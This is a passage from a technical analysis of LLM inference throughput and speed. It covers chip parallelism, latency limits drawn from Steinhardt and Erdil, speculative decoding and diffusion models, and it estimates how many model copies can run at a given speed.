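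The alternative is to read prompts and write output on separate chips. DeepSeek used groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 320 to write, so that it could meet its latency targets and keep throughput high. Each chip in the writing groups held a single routed or shared expert, which usually processed no more than 256 tokens at once, and memory access was still the bottleneck. Shan and colleagues describe one pool of prompt-reading chips that feeds two writing pools, an ordinary one and a fast one.

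With separate pools, only some of a company's chips are running copies at any moment, so dividing all of its chips by the number needed per copy overestimates how many copies are running, by an amount that depends on the work. Coding agents resend their long histories at every step, but the system can reuse stored cache for most of the input, up to 99.2% in the median AgentX case. To do this, the system has to keep an agent's cache while the agent waits for a test to finish. If the cache stays in the chips' main memory, it takes up space that another copy could use to generate text.

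Agents that pause between requests are a much more serious problem for a small batch than for a large one. When one of 256 copies pauses, another can take its place while the rest carry on. On a server that serves one copy at a time, a pause leaves all eight chips idle until the next request arrives. In the TileRT setup, the software that distributes requests holds them back while the server is busy, so a company has to choose between making agents queue and leaving fast servers idle some of the time. Shan and colleagues see a further risk with chips built only for speed. Ordinary graphics chips can be switched from fast to slow work within hours as demand changes, but a buyer who overestimates the demand for speed is left with idle specialised machines.

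Uneven text lengths can make a provider miss a latency target even when the batch is full. Suppose a provider runs the B200 server with 256 copies at 20,000 tokens each, which in the ideal case gives each copy 62 tokens a second, and promises users 60. If 32 of the copies grow to 140,000 tokens, as a coding agent's history easily can, their caches together become as large as those of the other 224, and each pass takes 20.3 milliseconds instead of 16.1. Since all copies share the pass, all 256 drop to 49 tokens a second, including those with short texts. The provider could meet its target with about 280 copies if all the texts were short, but with only about 160 if one in eight were long.

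## Splitting one model over more chips to make it faster

Once a batch is down to a single copy, a company that wants more speed can spread the model over more chips, so that each chip reads less of it. Those chips could have been running other copies, so whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much speed they add.

### Sharing out every layer

Most of a layer's weights are in a few large matrices. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every matrix, and all the chips work on the same token at the same time. A single H100 reads the 70-billion-parameter model in 20.9 milliseconds, enough for 48 tokens a second. Eight H100s would read it in 2.6 milliseconds, enough for about 380 tokens a second.

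In practice the gain is smaller, because each chip computes only part of the result. Before the next step can begin, the chips have to add up their partial results and send the total to every chip, an exchange called an all-reduce. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 all-reduces per token.

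Taneja and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model, on Nvidia H200 chips, using software that had already removed most other delays. One chip took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43, so eight times the hardware made the model 1.9 times as fast. Exchanges between the chips took 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds. Working separately, the eight chips could have run eight copies at 366 tokens a second each, instead of one at about 700. A model this small gains less from splitting than a larger one would, because one chip can already read it quickly.

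The time spent sending data between chips also depends on how engineers cut the matrices. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) compared two layouts on Google's TPU v4 chips. If the matrices are cut in one direction, this time stays the same however many chips are used, but if they are cut in both directions, into roughly square blocks, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips. The square layout needs twice as many exchanges and becomes faster at about 16 chips.

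### Steinhardt's square law

In 2022, Steinhardt argued that splitting could go much further than companies were taking it. His reasoning starts with a single matrix, cut into square blocks with m numbers on a side, with one block on each chip. The batch has b copies, and every number takes two bytes. To multiply its block by the batch, a chip performs 2m²b operations. It moves 2m² bytes of weights and 4mb bytes of the copies' data through its memory, and sends or receives another 4mb bytes over the network. The slowest of the three jobs sets the pace:

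time = the largest of 2m²b ÷ operations per second, (2m² + 4mb) ÷ memory bandwidth, and 4mb ÷ network bandwidth

Dividing both m and b by some number k shrinks the arithmetic by a factor of k³ and the memory and network traffic by a factor of k². If the three jobs took about equally long before, the multiplication now finishes k² times as fast, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of the time. Because the blocks are smaller, each instance needs k² times as many chips, and it serves only 1/k as many copies. A fixed stock of chips therefore runs 1/k³ as many copies, each k² times as fast.

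The table applies this to one of Steinhardt's examples, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. His figures for an A100 are 312 trillion operations a second, 1,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 400 gigabytes a second of network bandwidth. The first row uses blocks of 2,048 and a batch size of 256. All times are in microseconds.

| k | Copies on 64 chips | Arithmetic | Memory | Network | Relative speed | Relative speed with a fixed delay of 1.5 microseconds |
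|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 16 | 4.4 |

Without the last column, each doubling of the cost per token quadruples the speed, and there is no upper limit on speed in the formula.

Steinhardt knew that latency would limit this speedup. Latency is a delay in memory and network that does not depend on how much data they move. He estimated it at one to two microseconds per multiplication but left it out of his analysis. The last column shows how soon it matters. With a delay of 1.5 microseconds, running 1/64 as many copies makes each one 4.4 times as fast instead of 16 times, and the speedup stays below 6 times for any value of k.

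His estimate for real clusters did include the delay. He allowed four to five microseconds for each multiplication and counted 160 multiplications in a row for Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. That comes to 0.7 milliseconds per pass, or about 1,400 tokens a second.

### Why extra chips eventually slow a copy down

In a paper for Epoch AI, Erdil argues that nobody served models at anything near such speeds because the fixed delays occur several times in every layer and get longer as more chips take part.

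The simpler of his two models covers a dense model with short texts. When many chips cut the matrices in both directions, each layer needs four exchanges, one for each matrix multiplication that has to wait for the one before. The chips form a grid, and each exchange involves one row or column of it, which is √N chips if the instance has N. Suppose those chips pass data around a ring. They need √N − 1 hops to add up the results and as many again to distribute the total. At about one microsecond per hop,

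delay per exchange = 2 × hop delay × (√N − 1)

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange + R ÷ N

Here R is the time a single chip would need to read all the weights. The formula has no term for arithmetic because, up to the critical batch size, the chips can do it while they read the weights.

More chips make the second term smaller and the first term larger, so at some point another chip slows the copy down. To find that point, write D for layers × exchanges per layer × hop delay. The time per token is then R/N + 2D(√N − 1). Its derivative is zero when R/N² = D/√N, which gives

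best number of chips = (R ÷ D)^(2/3)

shortest time per token = 3 × R^(1/3) × D^(2/3) − 2D

Money does not come into this. A company with unlimited chips would still stop at that number if it wanted the fastest possible copy.

Llama 3 70B's weights, for example, take up about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits. An H100 with Erdil's figure of 3.3 terabytes a second would read them in 43 milliseconds. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, D is 0.32 milliseconds, and the best number of chips is 26.

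| Chips per instance | Reading, milliseconds | Exchanges, milliseconds | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 46 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |

The ceiling of 234 tokens a second is about a sixth of Steinhardt's 1,400 for a model of the same size and depth, even though the H100 is a much better chip than the A100. Most of the gap comes from the exchanges between chips. Steinhardt allowed for 160 delays of 1.5 microseconds, or 0.24 milliseconds in all, while Erdil allows for 320 delays of about 8 microseconds.

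Trading copies for speed works fairly well at first. Going from two chips to eight makes each copy 3.3 times as fast and leaves the company with a quarter as many copies. Going from 8 to 26 makes each copy only 1.5 times as fast, and the number of copies falls by more than two thirds. The simple model probably understates the cost of speed. Its fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as its cheapest, which Erdil himself calls unrealistic. The model leaves out the time needed to send the data itself, which grows with the batch, so in practice a company that wants speed has to cut the batch as well.

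His full model includes that time, along with the KV cache, mixture-of-experts models and more realistic delays. In it, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, more if many chips take part, plus 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of eight-chip servers. Starting each multiplication takes 4 microseconds. With speculative decoding, which gets several tokens out of one pass, the maximum speeds on H100s are 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on 24 chips, 122 for Llama 3.1 405B on 48, and 215 for DeepSeek-V3 on 14. DeepSeek-V3 needs only 14 chips, despite being by far the largest of the three, because a lone copy reads only 37 billion of its parameters, which leaves little reading to split between chips.

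On this hardware, then, DeepSeek-V3 could not reach even 250 tokens a second, the lower of the two speeds needed to test *AI 2027*. The last stretch of speed is also extremely expensive. Erdil's suggested compromise between speed and cost for the same model is a batch of 247 on 54 chips, at 116 tokens a second. That is 4.6 copies per chip, compared with one copy for every 14 chips at the ceiling. The company would give up 63 of every 64 copies to make the rest 1.9 times as fast. Under Steinhardt's law, the same sacrifice would make them 16 times as fast. (The ceiling is an extreme setting, and a batch of two or three would presumably run nearly as fast as a batch of one.)

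### Rules of thumb and the PaLM data

For large models, the last term in the formula for the shortest time is small, so the shortest time is approximately proportional to R^(1/3) × D^(2/3).

Doubling the memory bandwidth or storing the weights in half as many bytes halves R, which makes a copy only 26% faster. Halving the delay per hop makes it 59% faster. H100s have roughly two thirds more bandwidth than A100s, but in the full model they run Llama 3 70B 15% faster, at 152 tokens a second instead of 132.

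Doubling a model's depth slows it more than doubling its width. Doubling the number of layers doubles both R and D, so it doubles the time per token. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the parameters but adds no exchanges, so the time rises by only 59%. A company that wanted fast copies could train a shallower and wider model, or one with fewer exchanges per layer. Google reduced the exchanges per layer in PaLM, its largest language model in 2022, by computing attention and the feed-forward step in parallel. When Pope and colleagues put the two steps back in sequence, each pass took 14% longer.

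If larger models are deeper and wider in the usual proportions, with depth growing as the fourth root of the parameter count, their maximum speed falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the parameter count. A model a hundred times as large would have a tenth of the maximum speed.

Erdil tests this rule against 2022 data for PaLM running on TPU v4 chips. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds for the version with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Starting from the smallest version, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The fit is good, but the evidence is limited because the sample is only three versions of one model family. Pope and colleagues had also already noted the square-root pattern, so Erdil's model explains a known pattern rather than predicting a new one. Commercial speeds from 2024 give some further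 support. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 for the 70B version, and the fastest provider using Nvidia chips offered about 150. The rule covers only dense models.

The PaLM data also allow a rough check of Steinhardt's law. With 16-bit weights on 64 chips, the 540-billion-parameter version served 512 copies at about 11 tokens a second each, or 64 copies at about 27. Running one-eighth as many copies made each one 2.5 times as fast, where the law predicts a factor of 4. Storing the weights at 8 bits raised the speed of the 64 copies to 35 tokens a second each. The law was wrong by less than a factor of two at these low speeds, and its large errors occur closer to the speed ceiling.

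### Splitting by layer or by expert

Pipeline parallelism is another way to divide a model, besides tensor parallelism. Each group of chips holds some of the layers, and a token passes from one group to the next. Only one group at a time works on a given copy's token, so the copy has to wait for every group to read its weights in turn. The other groups work on other copies in the meantime, so adding groups increases total output but doesn't make any one copy faster.

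A company can get that extra capacity more simply by starting a second instance, which needs no communication with the first. Epoch AI therefore concludes that pipelines help only when memory is short, which on H100s happens only below about 40 tokens a second. The exception is hardware with very little memory per chip. Groq's chips, for example, hold about 230 megabytes each, so they need long pipelines to fit a model.

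Pipelines can still be faster when the links between chips are slow. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports tests in which two small machines shared Llama 3.1 8B. Tensor parallelism needed 64 exchanges per token. Over an ordinary network protocol, each exchange took 143 microseconds, adding about 9 milliseconds per token, and the pipeline was faster. On the same chips, a protocol with less overhead cut each exchange to 27 microseconds and the total to 1.7 milliseconds, which made tensor parallelism faster.

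Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each chip holds different experts, and the system sends each token only to the chips that hold the experts it needs, then collects the results. With eight active experts, a token goes to at most eight chips, whether the instance has 16 chips or 256. Expert parallelism therefore needs much less communication than tensor parallelism, and Erdil assumes a provider will use it as far as the number of experts allows.

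Expert parallelism does less for a single copy. If 64 chips share the experts, at most eight of them have routed experts to compute for one token in a given layer, and the rest are idle. Taneja and colleagues prefer tensor parallelism for single-copy speed because expert parallelism divides the work so unevenly. With hundreds of copies in the batch, every chip usually has experts to compute, so expert parallelism is mainly useful for running many copies at a moderate speed.

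Long texts need another kind of split. Tensor parallelism divides the KV cache by key-value heads, and many models have only eight. With sixteen chips, each would still have to read an eighth of the cache. DeepSeek's compressed cache behaves as if it had a single head, so every chip would have to read all of it. *Helix Parallelism* (Bhatia, More and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each chip a different stretch of the text during the attention step, then splitting the feed-forward weights across the same chips. In simulations of a GB200 rack with texts of a million tokens, this raised the top speed by up to 1.5 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.13 times for Llama 3.1 405B. It also allowed up to 32 times as many copies of DeepSeek-R1 to run at the same speed.

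### What newer hardware changes

Erdil's ceilings assume delays typical of H100 servers and the standard Nvidia communication library, both of which have improved. His figure of 6.8 microseconds per exchange is not a physical minimum. Epoch AI quotes 30 microseconds for another setting of the same library, while *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports 2.5 microseconds for a complete small exchange among H100s and 3.3 among the newer B300s. Much of that time is spent checking that every chip is ready, and Wang, Li and Zhao's software shortened exchanges on B300s by a median of 29%.

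Taneja and colleagues cut the time for an exchange among eight H200s from 5.1 to 2.4 microseconds, partly by letting the network switch add up the results. With their method, an exchange took 2.36 microseconds on two chips, 2.39 on four and 2.44 on eight, so the delay hardly grew, whereas in Erdil's model it grows with every added chip. On eight chips, the exchanges for a language model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would take 0.4 milliseconds per token. Erdil's full model, with four longer exchanges per layer, gives 2.9 milliseconds on the same number of chips.

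He also assumes that chips cannot read weights while they wait for an exchange, but they can read ahead if there are enough of them. He estimates that about 35 H100s could hold an entire layer of a 70-billion-parameter model in the small, fast memory on the processors themselves.

These improvements reduce the time chips spend communicating but don't eliminate it. In the workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, exchanges between chips took 11% of decoding time, and *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 30 to 40% when many chips share a model.

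Delays still jump when a model is split over more chips than one fast-linked group contains. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, which are linked in groups of eight, *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) reports that an exchange among 64 chips takes 6.5 times as long as one among eight. The feed-forward part of a layer was 55% slower on 64 chips, although each chip had an eighth as much work. Software causes some of the delay. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports that on one supercomputer, Nvidia's library took 1.5 to 2 times as long as a rival to send mid-sized messages between servers.

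Newer racks connect far more chips with fast links. The GB200 system tested in *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) connects 72 chips this way, so a 64-chip instance can avoid the slower links that Erdil accounts for.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), by Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia, estimates upper limits on the speed of such groups. It assumes chips with 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, near-perfect use of memory, three exchanges per layer and 1.5 microseconds per exchange in large groups. With 128 chips, one copy would reach about 2,100 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, 780 for Llama 3.1 405B and 660 for DeepSeek-V3. For the 405B model, 128 chips are faster than eight even when each exchange takes 10 microseconds, which suggests that Erdil's optimal chip counts are too low for well-connected hardware.

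There still seems to be a best number of chips, however. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) simulated a future group of 576 linked chips serving a mixture-of-experts model with 5 trillion parameters. With small batches and texts of up to 64,000 tokens, speed peaked at 64 chips with conventional switches and at 128 with optical ones, then fell as data passing between chips had to cross a second level of switches. With texts of 5 million tokens, a single copy spread over 512 chips reached 458 tokens a second with conventional switches and 698 with optical ones. The same 512 chips could instead hold at most 16 copies handling texts this long, each running at roughly 100 tokens a second. Most of the team work for Salience Labs, a photonics company, and the simulated chips are projections, so the advantage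 of optical switches is less certain than the general relationship between speed and the number of chips.

Larger groups can also increase the number of copies at a given speed. To generate 400 tokens a second, the DeepSeek-sized model from the B200 example must finish each pass in 2.5 milliseconds. If each of the 61 layers needs two exchanges of 3.3 microseconds, 2.1 milliseconds remain for reading memory. With 20,000 tokens of context per copy and ideal use of bandwidth, an eight-chip server can run 5 copies, so nine separate servers can run 45. If the same 72 chips form one instance, they can read 1,200 gigabytes in that time, enough for all the weights and the caches of about 380 copies. As in Epoch AI's rack, the gain comes from 72 chips sharing a single set of weights.

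Davies and colleagues report a similar result at lower speeds. With long texts and about 42 tokens a second per copy, DeepSeek-V3 produces 1,400 tokens a second in total on 8 chips and 112,000 on 128, which is 80 times the output from 16 times the hardware.

The figure of 380 copies is certainly too high for a real rack. Exchanging data among 72 chips takes longer than among eight, and with hundreds of copies the chips also have much more data to send. If the chips reached only 30% of their rated bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's benchmark fit, the single instance could run 20 copies at 400 tokens a second, and the nine separate servers could run one each.

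## Speculative decoding and its limits

Apart from Epoch AI's speed ceilings, the calculations so far assume that a forward pass produces one token per copy. With speculative decoding, it produces several, because a small, fast model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model can process these guesses in parallel because they already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. As long as reading the weights determines how long a pass takes, checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one.

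### Guessing ahead without changing the output

A round with four drafted tokens goes like this:

1. The drafter writes four tokens, one after another, and the software notes the probability q that the drafter gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all four in one forward pass, which yields its own probability p for each.
3. From left to right, the software accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). It keeps every token that the large model rates at least as likely as the drafter does, and half of those that the large model rates half as likely.
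4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the drafter underrated, in proportion to p − q.
5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

Speculative decoding produces text with the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the large model gives "Monday" a 60% probability and "Tuesday" 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes "Monday" 80% of the time, and the software accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "Monday" appears 60% of the time. The software accepts every "Tuesday", which accounts for another 20% of cases. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "Monday" and substitutes "Tuesday", the only word to which the drafter gave too low a probability,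 bringing the total for "Tuesday" to 40%.

In general, suppose the drafter gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The token is drafted and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q. Replacements are drawn in proportion to the drafter's shortfalls, where a token's shortfall is p − q if p is larger and zero otherwise. The total chance of a rejection equals the sum of all the shortfalls, so the token comes out as a replacement with probability equal to its own shortfall. The two probabilities add up to p.

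In real systems, output differs slightly with and without speculation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that answers to the same prompts differed in length. But the lengths also changed with the batch size when they used no speculation, and in no consistent direction, so they attribute the differences to rounding errors on the chips.

### How many tokens a pass yields

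Let a be the acceptance rate, the probability that the software keeps a drafted token, and d the number of drafted tokens. Each round yields at least one token, because a rejected token gets a replacement. It yields a second only if the first draft passes, which has probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The sum is

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^d = (1 − a^(d+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

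With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafted tokens, each pass yields 3.36 tokens on average. Epoch AI's formula gives 2.95 because it uses the draft length d in place of d + 1, which leaves out the extra token after a fully accepted draft. Lengthening the draft soon adds little, since at 80% acceptance even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per pass.

The drafter's own time counts too:

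time per token = (time for a large pass + d × time for a drafter pass) ÷ tokens per pass

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 20.9 milliseconds per pass on an H100, and a drafter with 8 billion parameters needs 2.4. Drafting four tokens and checking them takes 30.5 milliseconds and yields 3.36 tokens on average, so the copy runs at 110 tokens a second instead of 48. Drafting five tokens would raise the speed to 112 tokens a second, but drafting more than five would lower it again.

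A drafter has to be fast as well as accurate. Liu and colleagues paired Llama 3 70B with a drafter that took an eighth as long per pass as the model itself, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B with one that took three eighths as long. Qwen3-8B's drafter had the higher acceptance rate on school maths problems, 81% against 75%, but sped its model up far less. With three drafted tokens at a time, the speedup formula gives about 1.4 times for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 times for Llama 3 70B.

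Erdil's full model for Epoch AI includes the delays between chips. With Llama 3 8B as the drafter and 80% acceptance, speculation makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost per token and Llama 3.1 405B about twice as fast. (The gain for the 70B model may be too high. The paper's own example setups, at almost equal cost, run at 69 and 95 tokens a second, a difference of 38%.)

At the same cost per token, a given set of chips produces the same total throughput, so if each copy runs twice as fast, the chips can run only half as many copies. In Erdil's setups for the 405B model, the speed rises from 35 to 71 tokens a second while the number of copies per chip falls from 2.6 to 1.1. Speculative decoding still greatly improves the tradeoff between speed and copies, because without it, running copies faster would also reduce total throughput.

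### When speculation costs copies

If the company keeps the batch size, and so the number of copies, the same, the outcome depends on whether the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. Checking four drafted tokens means processing five positions per copy instead of one. Up to a fifth of the critical batch size, the chips can do this while they read the weights, so every copy speeds up and total throughput rises by the same factor. In larger batches, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and some of that arithmetic is for tokens that the software then discards.

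Speculation stops paying when a round takes as long as the large model alone would need for the same number of tokens. For a dense model with short texts, this gives

break-even batch = critical batch size × (tokens per pass − d × drafter pass ÷ large pass) ÷ (d + 1)

For the example it is 295 × (3.36 − 0.46) ÷ 5, or about 171 copies. The table ignores the KV cache.

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second per copy, plain | With four drafts |
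|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 110 |
| 59 | 48 | 110 |
| 118 | 48 | 65 |
| 171 | 48 | 48 |
| 295 | 48 | 30 |

At 48 tokens a second, the chip could serve 295 copies without speculation but only 171 with it, so a company content with that speed should turn speculation off. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the break-even point falls to about 87 copies. Shorter drafts raise the break-even point, so a server can shorten its drafts as its batch fills up.

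Long texts change the break-even calculation because the chips read a copy's cache once per pass, however many draft tokens they check. In Llama 3 70B, an H100 takes 0.78 milliseconds to read one copy's cache for 8,000 tokens and about 0.45 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for five positions. Both times grow in proportion to the number of copies, so the arithmetic never takes longer than reading the cache, and there is no break-even batch size.

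Speculative decoding needs a drafter with a small cache. Llama 3 8B stores 40% as much cache per token as the 70B model and reads its cache for every token it drafts, so drafting four tokens takes more cache reading than one pass of the 70B model. Erdil's long-text calculations assume a hypothetical drafter with a far smaller cache. Models with DeepSeek's compressed cache gain less from speculative decoding, because they need more arithmetic for each byte of cache. For example, when the B200 server's memory is full of 20,000-token texts, each pass takes 22.5 milliseconds of reading and 11 of arithmetic. Checking four drafted tokens raises the arithmetic to 55 milliseconds but produces an average of 3.36 tokens, which is 1.4 times as fast as decoding without a drafter.

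Speculative decoding has a further drawback for mixture-of-experts models, because each drafted token may use different experts, whose weights must also be read. For a single copy on the B200 server, checking four drafted tokens roughly triples the gigabytes read per pass, so the ideal speed rises by only slightly more than 10%. The gain is larger in a real system because several tokens share the fixed delay of each pass. With the corrections that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, the estimated speed rises from 143 to about 300 tokens a second.

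Speculative decoding raises the ideal number of copies this server can run far more at 250 tokens a second than at 400, the two speeds needed to test *AI 2027*. At 250, a pass that yields 3.36 tokens can take up to 13.4 milliseconds. That is long enough to read every expert, after which each further copy adds only the time to read its cache, so the ideal count rises from 13 copies to nearly 130. At 400, the pass can take only 8.4 milliseconds, and the ideal count rises from 7 to 9. With the corrections, the server can run one copy at 250 and still none at 400. All these counts leave out the drafter's time and assume an 80% acceptance rate, which is high for four drafts in a row.

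### What drafters achieve in practice

Most current systems use a drafter built onto the large model. EAGLE and its successors train a small extra network, about one layer deep, that predicts the next tokens from the large model's internal results. For Llama 3.1 8B, this network adds 3% to the memory for weights. Multi-token prediction does something similar with extra output heads trained together with the model from the start. The simplest method, n-gram drafting, has no draft network. It looks for an earlier place in the text where the last few words appeared and copies what followed them.

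Developers used to report gains for one copy at a time, which makes the method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested several drafters in the serving program vLLM, on H100s and in batches as large as 128 and sometimes larger. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) covers EAGLE-3 in a newer version of vLLM, with three drafts. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran EAGLE-3 on a coding agent that solves programming-contest problems. In *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, Zeng and Zanette (2026) combined the newest version, EAGLE-4, with their own method, DICE. Before drafting starts, DICE draws the random numbers that decide whether each guess is accepted, so the drafter can concentrate on guesses likely to be accepted. The table gives throughput relative to plain decoding.

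| Drafter and model | Source | Small batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Liu and colleagues | 1.73 at 1 copy | 1.21 at 128 |
| EAGLE, Llama 3 70B, chat | Liu and colleagues | 1.96 at 1 | 1.72 at 32 |
| EAGLE-3, Qwen3-32B | *Inference for Reasoning Models* | 1.23–1.24 at 4 | 1.17–1.23 at 64 |
| EAGLE-3, Qwen3-8B, coding agent | Wang, Miao and colleagues | over 2.5 at 1 | below 1 above 32 |
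| EAGLE-4 with DICE, Qwen3.8-27B | Zeng and Zanette | 2.7–3.2 at 1 | 1.19–1.28 at 64 |

The gain shrinks as the batch grows in every row, but the studies disagree about the batch size at which it disappears. The coding agent benefits least. Wang, Miao and colleagues report that the software rejected 53% of the tokens drafted by EAGLE-3 and 89% of those drafted by the n-gram method. These figures overstate how poor the drafts are, because they count every token after the first rejection. Even an 80% acceptance rate with four drafted tokens means discarding 41%. Their own method, which drafts only from earlier steps of the same kind in the agent's work, cut rejections to 26% and stayed faster than plain decoding, with a speedup of up to 2.02 times.

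Some drafters generate a tree of alternative continuations, which speeds up a single copy but slows down a large batch. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that a tree of 21 drafted tokens raised the speedup for one copy from 1.65 to 1.85 times. At a batch size of 64, the tree was slower than plain decoding, while a chain of three drafted tokens was still faster.

Multi-token prediction gives a similar range of speedups. Liu and colleagues measured gains of 1.3 to 1.8 times for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. Its developers released only one prediction head, so the system reuses it for each drafted token, and acceptance drops from 92% for the first token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. With a single copy of Qwen3.8-27B on H200 chips, Zeng and Zanette measured 136 tokens a second without speculation and 300 with multi-token prediction. In their EAGLE-4 tests, the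 same model's speed rose from 127 to 405 tokens a second, and to 452 with DICE.

A single copy of a mid-sized model can already exceed 400 tokens a second on ordinary chips. Forecasts of very fast copies imply small batches, where speculation works best, so testing them against one token per pass would underestimate the achievable speed. For a throughput figure from a full server, multiplying by 1.2 is more realistic than multiplying by two or three, but many published benchmark results already include speculation.

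### Writing a whole block at once

Text-diffusion models go further and need no drafter. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them in parallel, in about 12 passes on average, until the text settles. It then adds the block to the cache and starts the next one. Google DeepMind made the model by retraining Gemma 4, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25 billion parameters for each token.

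On one H100 running one copy, the diffusion model takes 13.56 milliseconds per pass and produces an average of 19.7 tokens each time, or 1,456 tokens a second. The original Gemma 4 reaches 204 tokens a second on the same chip, and 303 with multi-token prediction. The diffusion model runs at more than 170 times human speed by Steinhardt's baseline for human thought.

Unlike speculative decoding, diffusion changes the output, and here it made the model worse. The score on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest fell from 88.3 to 69.1, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 77.1 to 69.1. The speed advantage also depends on small batches. At around 32 simultaneous requests, the original model with multi-token prediction overtakes the diffusion model in total throughput, although Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for batches. Older diffusion models lost their lead at batches of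 two to four in the tests of *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025). *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that on an A100, throughput levelled off at about 8 copies for these models and about 16 for ordinary ones. Diffusion models reach their limit at smaller batches because processing whole blocks uses up the spare arithmetic capacity that a larger batch would need.

In a measurement from the Google DeepMind report, a block of 256 tokens used about 84 of the 128 experts in each layer, whereas Erdil's formula for independent choices predicts practically all of them. Neighbouring tokens evidently share experts, so checking drafts with a mixture-of-experts model probably takes less time than the B200 calculation assumes.

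### When the drafter guesses badly

The acceptance rate depends on the text. *P-EAGLE* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS 120B, with EAGLE-3 drafting up to five tokens at a time, produced 3.5 tokens per pass on programming problems, 3.3 on school maths and 2.7 in conversation. N-gram drafting is usually the weakest method, but it can beat trained drafters when the output repeats much of the prompt, as in code editing. More random sampling also lowers acceptance. *Attention Drift* (2026) reports that even changing the template that marks the turns of a chat can lower it, for both EAGLE-3 and multi-token prediction.

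The evidence on long answers is mixed. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that an EAGLE-3 drafter for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on short texts, predicted the large model's output less well as the answer grew. After 12,000 tokens, it gave the large model's most likely next token a probability of only 1 in 600, although the large model had become more certain. Liu and colleagues found that acceptance rose during Qwen3-8B's long answers to science questions, where the reasoning repeated the same symbols and phrases. A forecaster therefore can't assume either pattern for an unknown model.

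A company could accept more drafts by relaxing the rule in step 3, but the output would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tests five such relaxed rules. One of them raised the number of accepted tokens per pass by 32% on Qwen3-8B but made the answers 40% longer, so the model needed slightly more passes in total. Accuracy fell most under the rules that saved the most passes.

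Drafters also become less effective when the large model changes. *FlexSpec* (2026) reports a test with Llama 2 7B as a fixed drafter for three versions of the 70B model. The acceptance rate was 72% for the base version, 45% after training on mathematics and 18% after training on code. In the H100 example with four drafts, those rates would give about 95, 59 and 40 tokens a second. The last is slower than the 48 the model reaches without a drafter. An AI company that keeps improving its model has to retrain the drafter each time or lose much of the speed. It can avoid part of the problem by training multi-token prediction heads along with the model at every update.

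## Reading copy counts off measured systems

Benchmarks of real systems provide a check on such estimates. InferenceX, an open benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, loads a model onto a set of chips, keeps a chosen number of requests running, and records the speed of each request and the total number of tokens processed. Each test produces one point on a graph of speed against throughput. The published curve leaves out any point that another beats on both measures, as SemiAnalysis' *Throughput* explains. Neighbouring points may differ in the number of chips and in how the model is split across them, so moving along the curve usually means reconfiguring the system.

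### From a curve to copies per chip

Dividing throughput per chip by the speed of each copy gives the number of copies per chip. In the configuration that Shan and colleagues plot, throughput is about 5,900 tokens a second per chip when each copy runs at 25 tokens a second, which works out to about 236 copies per chip. When each copy runs at 260 tokens a second, throughput is about 200 tokens a second per chip, or about 0.77 copies per chip. Making each copy about ten times as fast therefore reduces the number of copies per chip about three hundredfold.

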